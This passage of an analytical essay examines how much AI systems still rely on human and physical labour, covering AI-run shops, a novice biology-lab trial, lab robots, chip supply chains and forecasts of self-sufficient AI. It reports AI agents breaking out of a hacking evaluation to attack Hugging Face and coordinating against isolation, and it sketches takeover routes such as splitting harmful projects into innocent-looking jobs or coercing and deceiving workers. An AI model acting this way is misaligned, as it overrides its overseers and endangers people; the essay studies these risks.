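These agents are poor shopkeepers, but they had little trouble getting people to work for them, which is the step that matters most for a system without a body. People applied for the jobs, turned up and did what the agent asked, apparently finding an AI manager odd but tolerable. However, the agents haven't earned enough to keep paying them. The founders supplied the capital and signed the lease, and they can end either experiment whenever they like. An AI without a sponsor would first have to find money, and nothing in these experiments suggests that today's agents could reliably earn it by running a shop.

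### Whether helpers can carry out an AI's instructions

*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. How much an AI could achieve this way depends partly on whether its advice can make up for its assistants' lack of skill.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this on 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials to choose. The main sequence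 of tasks was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. The staff judging the results didn't know which group a sample had come from.

Four people with AI help (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the whole sequence. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The group with AI did better at some of the individual tasks. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they tended to succeed about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

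The trial's planners had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore better evidence against a very large benefit than against a moderate one.

Even so, the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions. In an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's researchers explains that expectations were high because OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialties. But a specialist who asks such a question already knows what has gone wrong and which details to mention, and a beginner may know neither. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and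 people who used the models more heavily didn't do noticeably better. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show how a skilled person carries out a technique.

One explanation was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and struggle to put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, suggests that this was only part of the problem. In the DNA task, people had to work out on a computer which pieces to join before joining them. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested the right pieces along with others. In their final attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used an unsuitable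 method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded.

So the models often failed at the part of the job that required no physical work. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. They may well be right about the DNA task. But 17 of the 29 people with a sound plan still failed at the lab work, and correct advice would not have helped them unless it also improved their technique.

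The trial's models date from mid-2025, and METR notes that companies released four new leading models while it was running. The essay proposes repeating such trials about every six months. No one appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. There are some signs that a different kind of assistance works better. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system that watches an experiment as it happens and can point out the step that caused a problem. Because LabOS can see the bench, it doesn't have to rely on a beginner's description.

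The trial also differs from the situation that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. A superintelligence could look for experienced technicians instead of beginners, or pay a commercial laboratory that didn't know who the customer was. On the other hand, the participants had a stocked laboratory from the first day and did the tasks separately, so the trial didn't test whether they could obtain materials or run a complete project.

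### Entering computer systems

An AI that breaks into a computer doesn't have to persuade or pay anyone, at least at first. Early signs of this ability appeared in tests, before any serious incident. In one, o1 found a way around the broken set-up of its hacking exercise. In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills, the agents went outside the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many of them communicated and joined in the attack.

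This is evidence for one part of Karnofsky's scenario, in which many copies of an AI work together against people's wishes. It is much weaker evidence that the copies would share a lasting aim, because these agents were all taking part in the same evaluation. They also depended throughout on computers that OpenAI ran and could turn off, so they were poorly placed to seize control of anything.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described a less successful attempt, which depended on getting malicious code into a piece of software. The code couldn't be added without someone's approval, and the software's maintainer rejected it. This kind of human check can't be relied on everywhere, since many projects have a single overworked maintainer and some have none.

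Access to a computer gives power over physical things only when the computer controls machinery or people obey what appears on its screen. In December 2015, human hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled substations and opening circuit breakers remotely. They couldn't stop engineers from going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, which restored the supply within hours.

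### Operating laboratory machines

Some companies and universities now let AI models direct laboratory robots, which replace the unskilled people who would otherwise do the manual work. In the largest published example, OpenAI's GPT-5 directed the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston, where a track carries samples between one-armed machines in glass cases. GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a fluorescent protein outside living cells, the robots made and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next round.

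*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that after six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost $422 a gram to make, compared with $698 for the best earlier result. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory had set the earlier record, told Scientific American the result was "a pretty big deal". One of the scientists involved had doubted that GPT-5 could design a single working experiment.

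It is hard to say how much of the saving came from GPT-5. People chose the problem, decided what to optimise and set limits on the model's experiments. The largest improvement came at the third step, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and data-analysis tools, and people also improved the DNA template and cell extract used in the mixtures. At that step the model could also read the Jewett laboratory's paper on the result it was meant to beat. As of June 2026 the work had not been peer reviewed, and Ginkgo's founders said people still had to supply the right questions and constraints, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

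AI does more of the process in a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Wu, Wang and colleagues set out the idea in a 2025 preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, and *Nature* published the team's results on a system called AutoDNA in November 2026. Several AI agents divide the work of searching the literature, choosing chemicals, writing the procedure and the code that runs the machines, and adjusting the next steps based on the results. The system tracks which of its more than 20 instruments are free, so that one stage doesn't hold up another.

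In its main demonstration, AutoDNA converted digital data into a DNA sequence, made the DNA, stored it, sequenced it and decoded the result back into data. 中村 (2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that the process took 11,382 machine operations and recovered the data without an error. Getting that many steps right in a row is impressive, given how few people in the novice trial managed three tasks. The comparison somewhat favors the machines, because engineers had installed the equipment and described each instrument's functions in a form the agents could use. People also restock the chemicals and repair the instruments.

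Most laboratories have nothing like this level of automation. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which finds that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it with experiments. An AI trying to do biology today could therefore use a few highly automated laboratories, whose owners would probably notice, or many ordinary ones, where it would need people to do the work.

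### How much would carry over to a superintelligence

It is easier to generalise to a superintelligence from present systems' successes than from their failures. If an AI that can't run a café can hire someone to work in one, a much more capable AI presumably could too. A failure is informative only if greater ability wouldn't have prevented it. Selling tungsten cubes at a loss and recommending the wrong pieces of DNA were mistakes of judgement, so we can learn almost nothing about a superintelligence from them. But cells that take days to grow, chemicals that run out and a maintainer who says no would be obstacles for any system that lacked machines of its own.

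Almost every case also involved people or equipment that people look after. The agents at Hugging Face came closest to acting alone, but technicians still maintain the servers they ran on. This supports the view that a new superintelligence would need humans for a time.

But an AI can need people's help without being under their control. The supplier who delivers bread to the Stockholm café has no reason to care who placed the order. An AI could divide a harmful project into ordinary jobs, so that no worker saw a reason to refuse. The maintainer stopped the malicious code because examining code was part of the job, but few people who post parcels or mix chemicals for a living have a similar duty to ask what the work is for. A worker who became suspicious could refuse, but the AI could then offer the job to others until someone accepted, unless the first worker had warned them.

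## The physical work AI still gets from people

The café in Stockholm has one human employee, but making the computers that run its AI manager takes a much larger workforce, with people working at every step, starting in quarries. A superintelligence would need people until machines could do that work.

### From quartz to a working computer

Chips start as quartz. Miners blast it out of the ground, and furnace crews heat it with carbon to extract silicon. Refineries purify the silicon until no more than about one atom in a billion is an impurity. Other plants melt it, draw it into a single large crystal and saw that into thin discs called wafers. The crucibles that hold the molten silicon also have to be extremely pure, and most of the quartz for them comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, the mines stayed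 shut until crews repaired roads and power lines.

Chip plants are probably the most automated part of the chain. Carriers on overhead rails take sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine, and people rarely touch a wafer. Even so, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, employs more than 80,000 people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in these plants and that people are there largely to fix the machines, though he adds that he doesn't know the industry well.

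Chipmaking machines also take a lot of human work. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on wafers, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the kind that prints the finest patterns. Each one has more than 100,000 parts and ships to the customer in pieces. ASML's engineers spend months assembling it and come back to maintain it.

Finished chips go into data centres, where pumps and fans remove heat automatically but technicians repair leaks, clean filters and replace broken parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware faults. Software restarted the training after nearly all of them, but it couldn't replace a failed chip. People build, fuel and inspect the power stations that supply the electricity, and crews repair the lines after storms. Drivers, sailors, pilots and dockworkers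 move everything between these places.

Some factories can run for a while with nobody inside. Fanuc, a Japanese company, uses robots to build other robots and says they can work unattended for up to 30 days. But the parts and electricity come from outside, and people return to do the maintenance.

If everyone died tomorrow, AI systems would probably lose power long before their chips wore out. Power stations would run out of fuel or shut down after faults that nobody fixed, while many chips could have kept working for years. An AI that wanted to survive without people would therefore have to keep the power on from the first day, but it would have years to restart chip production.

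Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need the work of tens of millions of people. She would like someone to go through the whole supply chain and count the people, machines and power stations involved.

### Self-sufficient AI and Cotra's three thresholds

Cotra proposed the idea of self-sufficient AI in January 2026 because she thought "artificial general intelligence" had become too vague to forecast. AI capable of doing all the work might still be unable to keep itself going after every human died. If people had still been running the power stations, it might not be able to build the robots it needed before the grid failed. The systems would also have to grow. They could start by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips, but eventually they would need new mines, chip plants and power stations. They would have to replace materials that ran short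 and cope with solar storms and pollution from their own industry.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will by early 2036. In a later essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes three thresholds any sector of the economy could cross on the way to no longer needing people.

| Threshold | What would happen if people stopped working in the sector |
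|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output might collapse, but machines alone would still produce something |
| Parity | Output would fall by less than if the AI systems stopped instead |
| Supremacy | Output would rise |

Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because no combine harvester can do the whole job alone. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people. Chess has passed supremacy, because a human partner now only makes the program play worse.

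Cotra is most interested in two sectors, AI research and AI production, by which she means everything involved in making and powering AI systems, including chip plants and power stations. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year, which would be around 2031. Similarly, she told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that she expects AI to surpass the best human experts at every remote computer task in the early 2030s.

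She then expects AI systems to learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need. If she is right, the remaining work would mainly be putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Her forecast for 2036 roughly describes adequacy in production, since AI would only just be able to maintain and copy itself. Supremacy in production would come later, when people would be worse than useless for any physical goal, from mining ore to launching a rocket.

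Adequacy is the threshold that matters most for whether an AI could survive without people, but crossing it wouldn't immediately make killing them a good plan. An AI that had only just crossed it would lose nearly all its industrial output if everyone died. A patient AI with no rivals might accept decades of rebuilding, while one competing with other AIs probably couldn't wait that long. The need for people would fade gradually between adequacy and supremacy, and Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether the few remaining workers are replaceable.

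### Why Lee expects a much longer wait

Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI is 50 years from now. He puts the chance that it arrives within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never arrives at 10–20%. He wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, so he and Cotra disagree mainly about the machinery.

He bases his forecast partly on robots he has reported on. Around 2020 he visited a university where small wheeled robots made by Starship delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The hardware needed no major breakthrough. Six years later the company is much larger, but the robots are still uncommon. Similarly, the software in Waymo's driverless cars handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

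These examples are a good reason to doubt that a working prototype will spread quickly. They are less relevant to chip production, because AI companies have much more to gain from additional chips than a university has from having robots provide lunch. Cotra expects TSMC to fall short of demand for AI chips, which will give companies a strong reason to automate whatever limits production. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay this automation by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work.

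**Hands.** Lee doesn't think today's humanoid robots come close to people at handling objects. They can dance, which is mostly a matter of physics, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't even have sensors to record the touch signals a robot could learn from. Others reply that robots could make up for poor touch with different sensors, as driverless cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

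Cotra thinks a lack of intelligence holds robots back more than their bodies do. Binder (2026) gives good evidence for this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Since the late 1940s people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms, and amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. Skilled people can evidently do a lot with crude tools for hands. Lee himself suggests that factories could fit bigger knobs to suit clumsy robots.

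Binder goes further and argues that any AI able to do every job that people do remotely could also operate a robot. Judging by present systems, this would take training on physical tasks as well as general intelligence. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for robot safety, report that models trained on large collections of robot data still fail at kinds of handling they haven't practised. A newer model, π0.5, can work in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen, but it learned this from a large mix of robot recordings, images and human labels.

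**Tacit knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, restarting the world's chip plants could take decades. His reason is that thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. The novices who had sound plans for assembling DNA but still failed in the lab had a milder version of this problem.

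Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly until it improved. Unlike apprentices, robots could also copy whatever one of them learns to all the others. But trial and error is slow and expensive when each attempt takes weeks and ruins wafers, so suddenly losing the experts would do much more damage than a gradual handover.

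Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough to support a large AI population if machines did nearly everything else. Lee thinks it would take far more, possibly tens of millions, because the tasks machines can't do are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile has one such task, someone has to be in Chile to do it. If a cable under a building has to be connected by hand, someone has to be there to crawl under and connect it.

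Binder, by contrast, calculates that if machines could do all but one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could move to the last one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This works best for a growing economy with plenty of people willing to move. It doesn't address Lee's point about the smallest possible workforce, which would still have to cover every site. However, Lee describes what a modern civilisation uses, and an industry that served only machines could do without farms, clothes and most of the goods that people buy.

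Lee also expects companies to keep combining people with specialised robots. If a machine bolted to the floor can do 99% of a job, hiring someone to bring it parts is cheaper than buying a humanoid robot. He would therefore take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were clumsy. Cotra would be just as impressed if specialised robots were taking over more and more of the chain.

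### How much durability matters

Lee's other main doubt is about repair. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying. A short working life would also slow the growth of a robot population, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose that factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year. If the robots never wear out, the number in service after *n* years is

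10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

which is about 82 million after 13 years and passes 100 million soon afterwards. If each robot lasts only a week, the only ones in service are those made in the past week. A population of 100 million then requires 5.2 billion new robots a year, and output reaches that level after 19 doublings.

| Working life of each robot | Time until 100 million are in service |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | About 13 years |
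| One year | About 14 years |
| One week | About 19 years |

Such a short life adds only about six years, because rapid growth makes up for a lot of waste. But the factories would then have to replace all 100 million robots every week. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it had to be replaced after one week, it would have done about $5,000 worth of work, a sixth of its cost. Robots like that couldn't produce enough to replace themselves, so people would have to keep supplying the difference. But a weekly breakdown is tolerable if the repair only takes a new elbow motor that costs a few hundred dollars.

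Makers of humanoid robots publish little about how often their robots break down. Figure, an American company, reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant, mostly loading sheet metal. A human employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Figure said the forearm failed most often.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They don't expect this rate to be a reliable guide to future growth, because the numbers are still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Four-legged robots, which companies already use for inspection and security, are a better guide. Manufacturers made about 81,000 of them, with output doubling every ten months.

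Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when funding is unlimited, and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Even if robot makers bought the entire current supply, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Production in the worked example would reach only 320,000 a year by 2030 if it had begun in 2025.

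Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot that matches a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable ones. The worked example falls in that range, but Denain and Rivière's estimates suggest it could happen faster. They assume that people run the factories, so a robot boom would at first increase the human work that AI relied on. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to operate the plants.

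### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder estimates how fast an economy could expand if robots and computers replaced every worker and all its output went into building more of itself. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium, for example, includes the electricity and ore used to make it.

Output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If half the output went to people instead, it would double about every 20 months. The longer version, *AI Industrial Takeoff*, finds that even if robots and computing power cost ten times as much as expected, output would still double in just over two years. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow this fast right away. Binder calculates that electricity generation would take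 about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, reach a similar figure for full automation but expect growth to speed up. In their account, AI begins by directing human workers, then runs robot factories that build more robots, and finally develops microscopic machines. Binder considers his estimate conservative because he assumes that technology doesn't improve.

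The most serious technical objection concerns chips. An AI population could manage with a shortage of almost anything except chips and power. A commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff* doubts that any amount of money could double the chip industry's output every year, given how complex the industry is and how long its equipment takes to build. Binder replies that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies could allow for long delays by starting more plants at once. His tables can't settle this, because they measure how much an industry costs, not how hard it is to learn.

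An introduction to a repost of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Fin Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, makes the broader criticism that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. This is fair, because the model starts after machines have learned to do every job, which is the part Lee doubts. But Binder does show that if Cotra is right about the skills, a shortage of machines probably wouldn't protect people's jobs for more than a decade or two.

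Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, is far more pessimistic about the skills. He lists 21 technologies that AI would need to maintain itself, including self-repair, obtaining materials and making spare parts, and concludes that without human help, AI could take more than a century to become fully self-sufficient. But he rated the difficulty of each technology by asking language models. Those ratings reflect what people had already written, so they add little to the forecasts of Cotra and Lee.

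### Microscopic machines

An AI might not need to reproduce today's industry. Cotra thinks a superintelligence in a data centre could direct people and robots in a laboratory to build tiny, perhaps partly biological, machines that copy themselves. Eventually the AI itself might run on bacteria-like machines that could copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. It would then no longer need lithography machines or Spruce Pine's quartz.

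Living things prove that small self-copying machines are possible. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* points out that a population of fruit flies can double its total weight in one to three days without a global supply chain. The commenter imagines engineered creatures that multiply like flies, merge into larger bodies and then build ordinary mines and factories.

Such machines would have to do more than copy themselves quickly. A bacterium that kept dividing every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but real bacteria run out of food long before that, and engineered ones would too. Engineered bacteria would also mutate, and natural selection would favour the copies that multiplied fastest over those that did the AI's work. No bacterium makes computer chips or runs a program anything like a modern AI, so the existence of bacteria doesn't show how hard such machines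 would be to design.

Biologists are still far from being able to design a cell from first principles. In 2016 a team led by Craig Venter cut a bacterium's genome down to 473 genes, close to the minimum it needed to live and divide. They didn't know what 149 of those genes did.

Lee compares the problem to building a mechanical bird. Aircraft are faster and larger than birds, but engineers can't make one that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. He accepts that an intelligent enough AI would probably find a solution, but he thinks a new approach of this kind could take decades to develop. Kelly's point about experiments applies too, since an AI would have to grow and test many failed designs. During that time it would also need a laboratory and a person or robot to work in it.

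Cotra replies that nobody can confidently put the chance of this route very low. That is reasonable, because the difficulty depends on how quickly minds far beyond human ability could make discoveries, and no one has any experience with such minds. The possibility is a reason to doubt any forecast based entirely on robot production, including Lee's median of 50 years. But it isn't good evidence for an early date, because nobody has a design whose progress could be measured.

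### Why being needed protects people only partly

As long as AI needs human workers, it can't kill everyone without destroying itself. Cotra accepts this, but she warns that AI systems could take over the world and stay in control while people still did essential physical work for them. The systems might also pressure or deceive people into building the machinery that would make AI self-sufficient.

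Lee thinks it could be technically possible for an AI to make all the important decisions for a society a decade or more before robots can replace people. Workers wearing cameras and earpieces would do exactly what it told them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with this. But AI agents have already hired people who seem content to work for them, and most jobs in such a society might look much like jobs today.

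A ruler can need workers and still control them. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of Norway relied on Norwegian staff at the Vemork plant to make heavy water for their nuclear research, and production continued under guard. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos using information from people inside the plant blew up the equipment, but production resumed within months. The occupiers' reliance on local people helped the resistance hurt them, but it wasn't enough to drive them out.

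If an AI needs tens of millions of people, it also needs most of what keeps them alive and skilled, such as farms, hospitals and schools. It would have to manage whole societies, in which many people could refuse, organise or sabotage something. Once it needs only a few thousand people, it could guard them all or find that many volunteers. Cotra thinks coercion and willing helpers become much more important to a possible takeover at that stage.

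Thirty million workers would be less than half a percent of the world's population. If an AI needed only them and the people who supported them, being needed would not protect anyone else. The people it did need would have some power over it, in Emerson's sense, but only if they could act together to stop work.

Governments could try to preserve this advantage by keeping some essential jobs in human hands. Yamakawa notes that people might delay AI's self-sufficiency to bargain with it, but warns that an AI trying to survive might treat the delay as hostile. Companies would also have to give up the profit from automating those jobs, and Cotra expects them to race to automate instead. Alt and colleagues write that people lose their practical understanding of a process once machines take it over. A government that allowed automation and later tried to reverse it might find that too few people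 still knew how to do the work.
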